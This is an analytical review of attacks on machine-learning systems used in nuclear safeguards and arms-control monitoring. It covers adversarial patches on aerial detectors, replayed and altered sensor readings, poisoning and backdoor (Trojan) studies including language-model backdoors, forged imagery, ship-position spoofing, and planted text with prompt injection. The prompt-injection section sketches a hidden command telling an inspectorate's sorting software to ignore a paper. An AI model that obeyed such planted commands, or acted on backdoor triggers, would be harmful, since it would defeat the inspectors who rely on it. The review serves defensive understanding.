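Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, average the detector's scores over thousands of video frames and divide the average with a patch by the average without one, so a lower ratio means a stronger attack. Roof patches produced ratios between 0.20 and 0.34 in a street, but one in a car park produced 0.75, a drop of only a quarter. Their table of physical results credits Du and colleagues, and the heights and cars match, so this is probably the same field data and not independent confirmation. The comparison with simulation is still useful. In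 simulation, strips around the car were the strongest design and cut scores by 86%. Outdoors they did worse than roof patches, probably because small errors in placement matter more when the pattern is not attached to the car.

*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports a very different result. The researchers fixed patches to the roof of a Jeep in the California desert, laid others along its route, and filmed from a drone, mostly at 400 feet (about 120 m). In digital tests, their larger patches had reduced one model's average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, from 0.45 to zero. A random pattern of the same size had reduced it to 0.27 just by covering things up. In the drone footage, the team found no frame in which a patch worked as intended.

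The RAND report by Zhang and colleagues appears to describe the same filming, but its assessment of the patches is slightly more favorable. At about 100 feet, the patches led the models to treat the Jeep as two separate objects, though even that effect disappeared higher up. The two accounts seem to differ mainly in their definitions of success.

The disagreement with Du and colleagues probably has more to do with scale. Du's team optimised its patterns at roughly the size they would have in the photographs, but Hartnett's team did not. For a model trained on satellite pictures at 30 cm per pixel, the smaller digital patch covered a square 48 m wide, while the printed one was about 1.2 m wide. In one purely digital test, resizing the patch or the picture to 89.5% removed the effect completely. Hartnett and colleagues also trained one patch to tolerate changes of size, but the results were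 no better. They acknowledge that they trained their models with limited resources and judged some of the results by eye.

### Distance, angle and weather

Image resolution limits what even a skilled attacker can do. At 30 cm per pixel, a roof patch the size of the one Du and colleagues used fills about four pixels by three, so a satellite camera would average any finer pattern into a dozen coloured squares.

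Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, put numbers on the effects of height and angle by simulating roof decals in colours that a particular printer could reproduce. They tested detectors, which draw boxes around objects, and segmentation models, which label every pixel. For the segmentation model that the attackers knew completely, the decal's success rate varied as follows:

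- With the camera looking nearly straight down, it fell from 69% at heights of 19 to 30 m to under 4% at 50 to 63 m.
- It fell from 29% within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees.
- It varied only from 11% to 17% with the time of day.

The optimised decals barely affected the detectors, which do the same job as the model that Du's team fooled. They succeeded 3% to 7% of the time, compared with 1% to 5% for a decal of the same size without an optimised pattern. Much of the apparent effect came simply from having something on the roof. Shrestha and colleagues argue that any detection attack reported without such a comparison is hard to interpret.

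Their tests included several architectures newer than YOLOv3. The attack had appreciable success against some models, including CLIPSeg, which takes a typed description of what to find, much as the FatCat prototype for safeguards does. Swin, which uses the transformer design familiar from language models, at first looked immune, because the attack succeeded 0.5% of the time, about the same as an unoptimised decal. The researchers then discovered that their optimiser had failed, and after they corrected it the rate rose to 5.9%. That rate is still low, but the increase shows that an attack can fail because of a fault in the attacker's software rather than the model's strength. The tests did not cover the much larger multimodal models that developers now favour.

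Shrestha and colleagues also printed decals, put them on die-cast toy vehicles and photographed these from distances scaled to match the simulation. The attack failed in all 21 pairs of photographs that fell within the simulated range of heights. If the true success rate were $p$, the chance of 21 failures would be $(1-p)^{21}$, and that drops to 5% when

$$p=1-0.05^{1/21}\approx 0.133$$

The result is therefore compatible with any true rate up to about 13%. The simulated rate was 12%, so the trial cannot show whether printing weakened the attack. The attack succeeded in one photograph taken from closer range, which fits the trend with height, but one success is too little evidence to prove anything.

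Bad weather makes detection harder even without an attack. In Woo and Lee's computer tests, simulated rain, snow, fog and changes in light reduced the detector's average precision on unpatched pictures from 56% to 34%. They also weakened the strongest patch, but only from an 86% reduction in score to 78%. A cheat could wait for fog, although radar satellites would still be able to take images through it.

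Zhang and colleagues conclude that a patch meant to work from long range would have to be at least the size of a football field, which rules out anything that moves. That size would not necessarily rule out a nuclear plant, which is stationary and has large roofs. A person would find such a pattern very suspicious, but would see it only by looking at a picture that the software had passed over.

They also argue that video helps the defender. Even a patch that worked 99% of the time would let the model identify a vehicle correctly once every 3.3 seconds on average. But the patch's failures may come in clusters, and a satellite that takes a few still pictures on each pass gives the model far fewer chances. *ColorFD* (2026) still describes making attacks on remote sensing both effective and physically feasible as a primary challenge. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*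 (2022) proposed patches to hide aircraft, which matter more to arms control than cars, and noted that several earlier attacks on aerial images had been purely digital.

Unlike a drone or satellite, a surveillance camera inside a plant is fixed, may be only metres from the containers, and works under lighting the operator controls. When Hartnett and colleagues photographed their failed patches close up with phones, the patches again caused many false detections. In computer tests by Shrestha and colleagues, a pattern fitted to a single picture succeeded in all 24 cases, while a printable decal that had to work for every vehicle and height succeeded in 10. Fooling a camera that always sees the same scene is closer to the easier, single-picture task. Extending these results to fuel containers is an extrapolation, since the trials used vehicles, but the reassuring results from drones and satellites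 should not be applied to the fuel hall.

### Backgrounds, reflectors and tyres

A deceiver may not need an optimised pattern. Gastelum, Shead and Marshall (2022) reported in *But it Looks so Real!* that backgrounds had an unexpectedly large effect on how well models recognised uranium cylinders, and that the cylinders' arrangement and position also mattered. They concluded that the models were learning the wrong features from the training data. For example, if most of the cylinders in a training set stand in similar yards, a model can score well by recognising the yard.

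Their slides describe these effects but don't quantify them. The team responded to the effects by creating new synthetic images with cylinders in rows, partly hidden cylinders, and *distractors*, which are irrelevant objects the model must learn to reject. The team still considered the problem unsolved and wanted to re-examine how the models learn, because adding more training data was not an option.

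This weakness is in some ways worse than an adversarial patch. An operator who moves cylinders to a part of the site unfamiliar to the model might cause a missed detection without knowing anything about machine learning, or by accident. If the inspectorate finds out, it cannot prove intent just because a cylinder is in front of a different wall, but the operator would find it very hard to explain an optimised pattern.

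Zhang and colleagues studied a similar problem in radar images by simulating corner reflectors, metal shapes that send a radar pulse straight back and show up as bright spots. Reflectors on vehicles reduced a detector's average precision from 57% to 32%, while reflectors scattered at random made no difference. Training the model on examples with reflectors brought average precision back to 56%. The researchers thought this was a poor tactic, partly because bright spots prompt people to look more closely.

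Russia may already have tried something similar with car tyres. In 2023, after repeated Ukrainian drone attacks on the Engels air base, satellite images began to show tyres on the wings and fuselages of Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers there. Both are nuclear-capable aircraft of the kind New START counted. DroneXL (2024), citing the Barents Observer, reported up to 20 tyres on each wing of Tu-95MS bombers at Olenya, a base inside the Arctic Circle.

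The usual explanation comes from Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, who said that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The Defense Post's *Russia Covering Warplanes With Tires to Confuse Ukraine Missiles* (2024) and other outlets reported her remarks that September. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* treated them as official confirmation of the tyres' purpose. But Moore was giving an example in a talk about AI models and data, and she presented no test results.

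Russia has not explained the tyres, according to SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?*. Some observers thought they might physically protect the aircraft against drones. Others think they are meant to fool a missile's heat-sensing seeker, which compares its view with a stored image. Oleniak's *Pentagon explains why Russians protect aircraft and their designs with tires* reports the view that the tyres change an aircraft's heat signature more than its visible appearance. If so, they may have little effect on a model that processes ordinary photographs. The tyres did not save the bombers that Ukraine hit in Operation Spider's Web, its June 2025 drone attack on several bases. SlashGear attributes this to how Ukraine carried out the attack, so the losses are poor evidence of whether tyres can fool computer vision.

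For arms control, the relevant risk is a wrong count. People immediately recognised the tyre-covered bombers in commercial satellite pictures, so the tyres could only distort an automated count that nobody checked. Russia has also painted Tu-95 silhouettes on the tarmac at Engels, which could raise such a count rather than lower it.

Moore worried that users would adapt too slowly. If they need six months to label new pictures and retrain a model to recognise aircraft with tyres on their wings, the adversary can switch to something else the next day. An inspectorate would probably be even slower, because it has fewer examples to learn from and must test a new model before relying on it.

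## False sensor readings, corrupted training data and fabricated sources

Radiation detectors, flow meters and seismometers send a model numbers, just as cameras do, so an attacker can fool the model with the same mathematical methods that work on images, without having to allow for weather, viewing angles or printer colours. The difficulty is getting access to the data. An attacker can change readings on their way to the inspectorate, corrupt the examples a model learns from, or publish false material for an analyst's software to find. People have already replayed readings at a nuclear plant, faked ships' positions and forged satellite pictures. The published attacks on models that analyse nuclear data were carried out in laboratories, most of them with simulated data.

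### Replayed and altered readings

A replay attack requires only a recording of a quiet period and a point between the sensor and its reader where the attacker can replace the live data with the recording. The attacker does not need to know anything about the model.

Altering live data is harder because readings from one plant depend on one another. An attacker who changes a tank's reported level must also change its reported weight and keep both consistent with the flow through the pipes.

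In *Exploiting Internet of Things (IoT) Data Streams*, Plachinda and Reyes (2022) apply this to safeguards. They describe AI that builds a *digital twin*, a software model that predicts how a plant should behave, and uses it to sort the large volume of data that sensors transmit to the IAEA. An intruder who intercepted the data could alter it until the twin no longer matched the real plant. A state could use this method to hide the diversion of material or the misuse of a facility. They offer a testbed for studying the threat but report no attack on it. They also call this use of AI widespread in safeguards, which is hard to reconcile with the IAEA's own statement that it is still identifying uses.

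Replay has worked in the field, though against a plant's own staff rather than inspectors. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant and came to light in 2010, contained code that recorded normal sensor readings and played them back during the attack. Ralph Langner, a German control-systems analyst, described this after analyzing the code. Stuxnet's makers needed detailed knowledge of the equipment at Natanz and a way into a network cut off from the internet. A plant operator who wanted to deceive inspectors would already have the knowledge and own the building, but would still have to get into the inspectorate's equipment.

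A case of possibly false radiation readings at Chernobyl is much less certain. After Russian troops seized the site in February 2022, the monitoring network around it reported spikes. The early explanation was that military vehicles had stirred up contaminated dust. Security researcher Ruben Santamarta later argued that altered data fitted the pattern better. Nobody has proved that the data was altered or established who might have altered it.

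An attacker can use false sensor readings to hide a real problem or to fake one. *Data Security Challenges in the Integration of IIoT and AI* (El-Khatib and Madani, 2026), which concerns the safety of plants that add networked sensors, gives a hypothetical example of each. In the first, an attacker lowers the reported temperature or pressure inside a reactor containment, so that staff delay emergency cooling. In the second, an attacker fakes high vibration in a turbine to force a needless shutdown. The paper also notes that altered data can confuse the investigation afterwards, which matters a great deal for verification. An inspectorate that discovers tampering in March may be unable to establish what happened in January if its only record of January came through the same data line.

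### Idaho's six scenarios

Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory for nuclear energy, has done much of the published work on attacking models that read plant data. This work concerns *advanced reactors*, new designs that might run with few or no staff on site and would use machine learning to recognise faults and recommend what to do. *Cyber Attack and Defense Use Cases for Autonomous and Remote Operations* (Spirito, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sets out ways to assess attacks on such systems. The laboratory then gave six scenarios from this work to student teams at Georgia Tech and Idaho State University. *Autonomous System Subversion Tactics* (Spirito, Gomez and colleagues, 2022) reports the teams' work.

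| Scenario | What the teams built |
|---|---|
| Poisoning a model that runs on a programmable chip | No prototype on a chip |
| Planting a "Trojan", a hidden trigger, in a model that recognises reactor faults | Prototype tested on simulated reactor data |
| Planting a lasting backdoor where engineers train their models | No separate prototype, though the Trojan work is closely related |
| Fooling the face recognition at a secure entrance | Evasion prototype, tested on a model of reactor states instead |
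| An insider copying a model by studying its answers | Prototype tested on simulated reactor data |
| Reprogramming the video surveillance that guards nuclear material | No prototype |

Each team succeeded in subverting a model, as Spirito and colleagues write, but not all six scenarios were shown to work. Some had no prototype, including the attack on video surveillance, which is the scenario closest to safeguards.

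The technique in that scenario, *adversarial reprogramming*, means feeding a model inputs that make it perform a different task from the one it learned, without changing the model itself. A follow-up paper, *Autonomous System Inference, Trojan, and Adversarial Reprogramming Attack and Defense* (Spirito and Lamb, 2023), gives only a notional example of it, and the example is poor because it just adds random noise to a model's readings. This doesn't make the model perform a new task, and random noise is a weak way to fool a model even at its original task.

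The evasion prototype is more informative. Eric Hill of Idaho State trained a neural network to identify the state of a pressurised water reactor, such as normal operation or a particular fault, from 27 simulated readings. It was right about 87% of the time. Hill then altered the readings using an iterated version of the fast gradient sign method, which takes many small steps instead of one. Changes of 1% or less made the network classify some faults as normal operation. This did not work for other faults, and he could not make the network mistake every state for every other.

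The small number of readings helps explain why. In a linear model with weights of 1 or −1, changing each of 27 readings by 0.01 moves the score by at most 0.27. The image classifier that Hill attacked for comparison takes 15,123 numbers per picture, so the same change could move its score by 151. Small changes can therefore have less effect on a model that uses a few dozen sensor readings, which is somewhat reassuring for process monitoring but not for instruments that record thousands of values.

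Hill also tried his altered readings on models he had not used to make them. One example fooled a *decision tree*, which classifies by a series of yes-or-no tests. Another model, which labels each case by its most similar known examples, mislabeled 7 of 12 altered cases but gave only 2 the label he wanted. A deceiver who wants a fault to look like normal operation needs that specific label, so 2 in 12 is the more relevant figure, though the sample is tiny.

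Emily Elzinga tested the copying scenario with software that automatically searches for a model that reproduces another model's answers. The copies ranged from close to visibly wrong. Someone with a good copy could practice an attack in private. This matters more in safeguards than in most fields because a failed attempt on the real system might alert the inspectorate.

Undergraduates did most of this technical work, which suggests the attacks do not take rare skill once someone has the data and the model. It also means the experiments were small. Chris Spirito, who led the project, cautioned that many of the report's written scenarios might be unlikely to succeed.

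The 2023 follow-up used a more realistic testbed at Georgia Tech, which connected a reactor simulator to real industrial control hardware. Spirito and Lamb assumed an attacker with physical access to the plant's internal network during a shutdown, a wired connection and thorough knowledge of the system. They showed that such an attacker could trigger an emergency shutdown of a normally running reactor by sending false readings of one valve's position.

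*Cyber threat assessment of machine learning driven autonomous control systems* is a journal article about the same Idaho research, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence. In both, the plant's operator is the victim. Under safeguards, the operator may be the attacker, and already has the access and knowledge that the study had to assume. However, the operator has these only for its own instruments, and the Idaho work did not attack a sealed IAEA instrument that signs its data.

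### Radiation spectra

A gamma-ray detector sorts gamma rays by energy into many narrow channels and counts those in each, producing a *spectrum*. Each radioactive isotope emits gamma rays at its own energies, so the spectrum shows which isotopes are present. Neural networks can identify isotopes quickly and from few counts, which suits a portable detector or an unattended monitor.

Radioactive decay is random, so a detector's counts vary even when the source stays the same. The counts follow *Poisson statistics*, so a channel that averages $N$ counts typically varies by about $\sqrt{N}$. A channel averaging 100 counts will often record 92 or 109. *Application of adversarial learning for identification of radionuclides in gamma-ray spectra* shows that small deliberate changes consistent with these statistics can still fool a neural network.

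As with pictures, the small changes add up. Suppose a linear model reads 1,000 channels of 100 counts each, with weights of 1 or −1. Chance typically moves the total by

$$\sqrt{1000\times 100}\approx 316$$

An attacker could shift each of 1,000 channels by only 5 counts, half its normal variation, always in the direction that helps the deception. No single channel would look odd, but the total would move by 5,000 counts, about 16 times as far as chance would usually move it.

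The researchers trained their network on simulated spectra and tested it on measurements from a real detector called Caliste-HD. They propose training the network on altered spectra as a remedy. The attack remains a laboratory result. An attacker has to reach the digital spectrum after the detector has recorded it to adjust each channel separately, so the demonstration provides little evidence of what someone could achieve from outside the instrument.

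Developers of these networks more often test them against accidental faults. Abdolpour, Masoudi and Fathi (2026), in *Comparison of nonlinear autoencoder and linear PCA dimensionality reduction in gamma-ray spectroscopy*, tested two ways of condensing a spectrum before identifying the isotope. Both were nearly perfect under ideal conditions, but the autoencoder, a small neural network, performed better when the detector's energy scale drifted by up to 20% in either direction. This is a useful test for an instrument in a hot or cold building. But drift stretches or squeezes the whole spectrum at once, and a network that tolerates it could still fail if someone deliberately altered individual channels.

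### Explosions and earthquakes

The most relevant published result for seismic monitoring comes from a 2025 study in the *Bulletin of the Seismological Society of America* by Joshua Carmichael and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory. They examined how well an advanced signal detector finds a small buried explosion when an earthquake's waves arrive at the same time. The study did not involve an attack on a model. For an explosion of 1.7 tons, the detection rate was 97% without an earthquake and 37% with one. The result challenges the view, set out in a 2012 report, that an earthquake could not hide an explosion in this way.

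An explosion of 1.7 tons is hundreds of times smaller than North Korea's weakest nuclear test. The inspected side cannot cause an earthquake on demand, and the test-ban network also has non-seismic stations. Still, the study shows that a detector's detection rate on clean signals can be a very poor guide to its rate on mixed ones.

The same team found that small earthquakes also hide one another. Within swarms of them, the detection rate fell from 92% to 16%. Earthquake catalogues therefore probably leave out many small events in busy regions. A model trained on those catalogues will learn from periods that look quiet but contained unrecorded earthquakes, so it will inherit this error even if nobody corrupts the training data.

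### Poisoning and backdoors

Unlike a false sensor reading, which misleads a model once, poisoned training data affects how the model interprets every later reading until someone retrains it on clean data. El-Khatib and Madani give the example of an attacker who alters maintenance records before a supplier trains a fault detector on them, so that the detector learns to treat the early signs of a fault as harmless.

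Sample and Eggers (2020) point out in *Artificial Intelligence for Digital Security and Protections* that someone can poison a model without false data, by changing the quantities and groupings of genuine data. An operator who staged innocent container movements for a Euratom camera would be doing this, since the pictures would be authentic and their labels correct.

A shortage of real examples of cheating makes the problem worse. Suppose an inspectorate has 20,000 pictures of ordinary operations and 20 staged pictures of a container leaving without permission. If ten of the staged pictures were mislabeled, half the model's examples of cheating would be wrong. Those ten would be only about one in 2,000 of the whole collection, so a spot check would probably miss them. Developers usually test a model on examples set aside from the same collection, so the test may be corrupted as well.

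Label corruption does not always work as the attacker intends. In the Idaho study, Tanya Sharma of Georgia Tech used an algorithm that picks the labels that should do the most damage when reversed. Her results made little sense when she attacked a simple linear model on reactor data. The model was only 72% accurate before the attack, and she thought it might not suit the data, her code might be faulty, or the attack might be wrong for this model. A model that compares each case with its nearest known neighbours lost accuracy steadily as she reversed more labels.

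A backdoor is harder to notice than a general loss of accuracy. Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for an input with the correct label $y$, and $t$ for the trigger. The attacker wants

$$f(x)=y \qquad\text{but}\qquad f(x+t)=y^{*}$$

where $y^{*}$ is the false answer. An ordinary accuracy test checks only the first condition. A buyer who runs such a test on a backdoored model will find that it performs well.

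Kallie McLaren of Idaho State built a backdoor of this kind, which the Idaho team calls a Trojan. Her network classified simulated reactor data as either steady operation or abnormal events. The trigger was a pattern based on the Apple logo, flattened into a row of sensor values. She retrained the network on a mixture of unaltered data and data carrying the trigger, and counted an attempt as a success only if the network then classified unaltered data accurately and responded to the trigger as intended.

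At first, about 75% of attempts made the trigger mean "abnormal", and about 50% made it mean "steady". McLaren then found that her program had been adjusting the wrong part of the network. After she corrected it, all 12 "abnormal" attempts and all 6 "steady" attempts succeeded. These runs are too few to show that the attack always works, since true success rates of 78% and 61% would each have a 5% chance of producing such a perfect record. Still, as with Shrestha and colleagues' attack on the Swin model, a fault in the attacker's software had made the model look more resistant to attack than it was.

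The attack was less stealthy on harder problems. When McLaren tried it on pictures of digits and clothes, with ten classes each, the networks became noticeably worse at classifying ordinary pictures, which might have exposed it. She also drew her test data from the same simulator as her training data. An attacker would need a copy of the model or something close to it, and a way to get the altered version installed. The attacker would therefore more likely be a supplier, a contractor or an insider at the inspectorate than a plant operator.

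Spirito and Lamb tested corrupted training data on their reactor testbed. An attacker with access to the training database altered the recorded flow of water into a steam generator so that it always showed its maximum value, and the system then retrained its models on the altered records. For a model that forecast total flow through the steam generator, the average error while operating conditions were changing rose about 25-fold, from 0.20 to 5.02. A second version, which software had designed automatically, was far more accurate before the attack but ended up worse, its error rising from 0.014 to 7.18.

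The system's other two models, which detect malfunctions and distinguish steady from changing operation, barely reacted. This is the most useful part of the result for designers of monitoring systems, because the forecast was badly wrong and the malfunction model reported nothing unusual. Spirito and Lamb expect that a real plant's safety systems would compensate, and that the most likely outcome would be a shutdown and an investigation. An inspectorate has no equivalent of an emergency shutdown to reveal that its model has learned something false.

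Ethan Brewer and colleagues at William & Mary reported in 2022 that networks trained on satellite images are also susceptible to backdoors. Nikolaus Dräger and colleagues later spread a trigger through an image's fine structure so that a person would not see it, and still reached high success rates. Both groups used research collections of labelled images and had full control over the training data. Neither group tested a working monitoring system, and an adversary would need a way to get images into the inspectorate's training set. Public image collections and ready-made models offer one, because many developers start from them.

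In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents were enough to install a backdoor in language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had learned from over 20 times as much text as the smallest. This weakens the common assumption that an attacker must corrupt a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models safer because they train on more data. However, the backdoor's trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and subtler behaviour may be harder to plant.

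Sample and Eggers wrote in 2020 that researchers had demonstrated every attack on their list, including backdoors and poisoning, in academic settings, but that not all were viable in operation. They rated none above ordinary cyber risks. For safeguards models, work published since then has added more laboratory demonstrations and a testbed, but no field case.

### Fabricated pictures

Open sources are the easiest route, because the adversary needs only a reasonable chance that the inspectorate's software will pick the material up.

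Forgery in this field is older than generative AI. In July 2014 Russia's defence ministry published satellite images to support its account of how Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 was destroyed over Ukraine. Two years later, arms control researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California examined the images with forensics software and concluded that someone had altered them. In 2015 an Iranian exile group said it had found a secret enrichment plant near Tehran, and its evidence included a photograph of a heavy shielded door. Other researchers soon found the photograph on the website of an Iranian company that sells safes.

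The second case shows how little skill a forger needs. The photograph was genuine and only the caption was false, so software that looks for image manipulation would have passed it.

Generative AI makes it easier to produce fake pictures that have no original to find. In 2021, Bo Zhao and colleagues at the University of Washington used a neural network to redraw satellite images of a Tacoma neighbourhood with the buildings and greenery of other cities. During the fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025, synthetic pictures and videos of it spread widely. BBC Verify, the broadcaster's fact-checking unit, found that the three most popular fake videos had more than 100 million views in total. Most such fakes are aimed at the public, and many are crude. The difficulty for an inspectorate would be the number of fakes, because each one that looks relevant takes up some of an analyst's time.

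How a forged satellite image reaches the IAEA matters as much as how convincing it is. The agency buys most of its satellite images directly from commercial suppliers, so an adversary would have to compromise the supplier or the delivery to insert a forgery. A fake posted online reaches only the agency's collection of public material, and the agency can buy its own image of the same place to compare.

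### False ship positions

Analysts follow ships to trace sanctioned cargoes, including goods for weapons programmes. Large ships carry a transponder for the *Automatic Identification System* (AIS), which broadcasts the ship's identity, position and course by radio so that vessels can avoid one another. Receivers on shore and on satellites collect the signals, and companies sell the resulting tracks. AIS was designed for safety, on the assumption that crews would report honestly, and its ordinary messages include no proof of who sent them.

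A ship's track can be false for three reasons. The crew can make the transponder broadcast a false position. An outsider can send fake messages to a tracking service. Or someone can interfere with satellite navigation, so that the ship broadcasts the wrong position without the crew intending it.

False sensor readings, corrupted training data and fabricated sources have all occurred outside the laboratory. In June 2021, ship-tracking websites showed a British and a Dutch warship sailing towards the Russian naval base at Sevastopol while webcams showed both in port at Odesa. During the June 2025 fighting between Israel and Iran, navigation interference affected close to a thousand ships a day in and around the Gulf, according to the maritime analysis company Windward. In December 2025, the United States seized the tanker Skipper off Venezuela. In the preceding weeks, its transponder had placed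 it off Guyana and Suriname, while satellite and other pictures showed it at a Venezuelan oil terminal.

No one has reported that any of these ships carried nuclear goods. But a smuggler of centrifuge parts would use the same radio system, and would need to control only the ship's own equipment to fake its position. AI that learns normal shipping patterns and flags departures from them could miss this, because a crew that invents its track can invent a normal one. Interference makes innocent ships look abnormal, and when a thousand of them report impossible positions, a ship that is faking its position no longer stands out.

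### Planted text

Analysts increasingly use language models to search, translate and summarise documents. Planted text can enter a model's training data or appear on a page that the model retrieves while answering a question.

The best-documented attempt involves the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian claims in dozens of languages. The sites attract few human readers, so researchers suspected that they were meant mainly for software. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots in March 2025 and found that they repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time.

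A later study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* found much lower rates than NewsGuard had. The chatbots it tested repeated false claims in about 5% of answers and cited the network's sites in 8%. The difference is probably due to the questions, since NewsGuard asked about specific falsehoods that the network had promoted. The later study found that the network's sites tended to appear in answers on obscure subjects that better sources had not covered. It attributed this more to the shortage of reliable material than to successful manipulation of the models. Both tests used 2025 chatbots, and current ones may perform differently.

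Even the less alarming explanation is a problem for nuclear analysts, because few reliable sources exist on a subject such as a suspected secret workshop. If a state or an exile group publishes 30 pages about such a place in several languages, those may be the only pages on it, and a model that finds them will summarise them.

Someone can also write a command into a document in the hope that a language model will obey it rather than just read it, a technique called *prompt injection*. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported that 17 research papers contained commands telling AI tools to review them favourably, in white or tiny lettering that human readers would not see. The authors apparently hoped to catch reviewers who let a chatbot do their work.

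A laboratory that wanted to hide sensitive research from the IAEA's sorting software could in principle insert a similar command in a paper, instructing the software to treat the paper as irrelevant. Trying this would take almost no effort, but whether it worked would depend on the model and on how the developer separates documents from instructions. Nobody has reported such an attempt against an inspectorate.

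## Whether authentication and hardened models hold

A digital signature makes it hard to alter a picture undetected after the camera has taken it, as long as nobody has tampered with the camera. It cannot show that the scene was not staged or altered. Hardening the model that analyses the picture helps against small edits to the file, but much less against changes to the scene. Many proposed defences for models failed once somebody who understood them tried to get round them.

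### Seals and enclosures

Seals show whether something has been opened but do not prevent it from being opened. The IAEA's traditional seal, which dates from the 1960s, is a coin-sized copper and brass cap that snaps shut over a wire loop. Unique markings inside allow inspectors to recognise a substitute. According to the IAEA's *Small Device Big Effect*, inspectors also use seals like this to protect their own equipment, including surveillance cameras. Trust in a camera's pictures therefore depends partly on its seal.

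Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory examined 79 different seals, some of them in use or under consideration for nuclear purposes, and found quick, low-tech ways to spoof every one (*Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals*). Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002) added another 198 seals in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*, and all of these failed quickly too. The programme as a whole demonstrated 289 attacks. Price was a poor guide to security, and high-tech seals were no harder to defeat than many simple ones.

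These tests are more than twenty years old, and a failed attempt in a laboratory has no consequences, whereas a plant operator has to succeed on the one seal that the inspector left behind. But a state can practise too, and the metal cup seal was in service for over 45 years, long enough for anyone interested to study it. Los Alamos National Laboratory itself cautioned that defeating a seal does not mean defeating the whole security programme around it. Johnston and colleagues also found that simple changes to a seal, or to how people use it, could often improve it dramatically, though users almost never made them.

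The IAEA has since adopted a new seal, the Field Verifiable Passive Seal, which carries a unique etched pattern, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The Los Alamos tests came before this design, so they are not evidence for or against it. New seals can also have problems of their own. In ageing tests of one prototype that changes colour when tampered with, some samples darkened on their own over a few months, and an inspector could have mistaken that for tampering.

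Even a perfect seal on a cabinet door is useless if someone drills through the side. *Tamper-indicating enclosures* deal with this by making the whole casing hard to repair without a trace. Smartt and Gastelum (2015), in *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures, A Current Survey*, describe several kinds:

- Anodised aluminium has a surface layer that looks different from the metal beneath, so a cut shows.
- Optical fibres in the walls carry light, and a break stops it.
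- Ceramic and glass shatter into pieces that are very hard to put back together.
- An instrument can pass eddy currents through an ordinary metal container and compare its electrical signature with an earlier reading, which reveals drilling or welding.

Each has practical limits. Casings get scratched in normal plant work, and an inspector may not be able to see the back of a large container. Fibres and sensors that monitor continuously need power, and their logs need protection, because an intruder could otherwise restore the original conditions and leave no record. Smartt and Gastelum also warned that new technology could help people attack both seals and enclosures, leaving the inspecting side at a disadvantage.

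### What a signature proves

The IAEA says its newer surveillance cameras have a protected core around the optical sensor and critical electronics, and secure the data with three layers of cryptography. To sign a picture, a camera computes a *hash*, a short number that changes completely if even one pixel changes, and uses a secret key to turn the hash into a signature. The inspectorate's computer recomputes the hash from the picture it received and uses the matching public key to check the signature against it.

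If someone intercepts the file and alters it with the Carlini-Wagner attack, the hash changes and the check fails, even if the pixel changes are too small to see and would have fooled the model. If the camera also signs the time and a running number, the check also fails when someone sends last month's picture in place of today's. For files sent from a plant to an inspectorate, this is a much better defence than any defence built into the model.

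A digital signature protects an image only as long as the signing key stays secret. In 2011 the Russian company ElcomSoft showed that it could extract the signing key from Nikon cameras and use it to sign altered pictures, which passed Nikon's own check. A safeguards camera has far better physical protection than a shop-bought Nikon, but the risk of someone extracting the key is why inspectors care so much about its casing.

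A valid signature also doesn't rule out tampering before light reaches the sensor. Baldwin, Sickafoose and colleagues call this "before the lens" tampering in *Authentication Approaches for Standoff Video Surveillance*, a Sandia paper for the IAEA's 2014 safeguards symposium. If someone put a photograph of a quiet room in front of the camera, the camera would still sign its image of the photograph.

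In 2020 the artist Simon Weckert pulled a handcart full of mobile phones along streets in Berlin, and Google Maps displayed a traffic jam. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a set of slides from Sandia (Kegelmeyer, 2023), uses this example to show that someone can deceive a machine-learning system without specialised mathematics. Signing the phones' reports would not have prevented the deception, because every phone was real and reported its true position.

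An inspectorate would also do well to hash and sign the model itself. Kegelmeyer cites work by Irad Zehavi and Adi Shamir, who edited the weights of a face-recognition network so that it identified new pictures of Morgan Freeman as Scarlett Johansson 91.51% of the time. Its overall accuracy was still 99.35%. As with other backdoors, an accuracy test would have missed the edit, but comparing the network's hash with the original's would have exposed it. The comparison can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the model when the inspectorate signed it.

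### Equipment that both sides have to trust

Authentication is hardest when the item being measured is a nuclear warhead. A future treaty might limit warheads themselves, which would probably mean taking radiation measurements of real ones. The measurements can reveal secrets about a weapon's design, so the inspected side will want to know that the measuring device does not store or transmit anything sensitive. The inspecting side will want to know that nobody has rigged the device to pass off a fake as a genuine warhead. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) calls the inspected side's check *certification* and the inspecting side's check *authentication*.

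The two checks interfere with each other. To certify a device, the inspected side has to examine it closely, perhaps with no inspector in the room, which gives it an ideal chance to tamper with the device. Under New START, inspectors who brought their own equipment had to send it, or copies of it, 30 days ahead. The inspected side could partly dismantle the equipment during an eight-hour examination with an inspector present, and it stored the equipment in its own building between uses.

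This was tolerable under New START because the treaty allowed only simple neutron counters, mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear. Inspectors held a known radioactive source to the counter and checked that the count went up. They did little or nothing to look for software tampering.

Some researchers address this problem with deliberately simple equipment that both sides design together and can inspect, sometimes built from old-fashioned electronics. The two sides can also make several identical copies, choose one at random for the measurement, and each take unused copies apart afterwards. Someone who tampers with one of four copies has only a one-in-four chance that the measurement will use it, and tampering with all four leaves evidence in every copy the inspector takes home.

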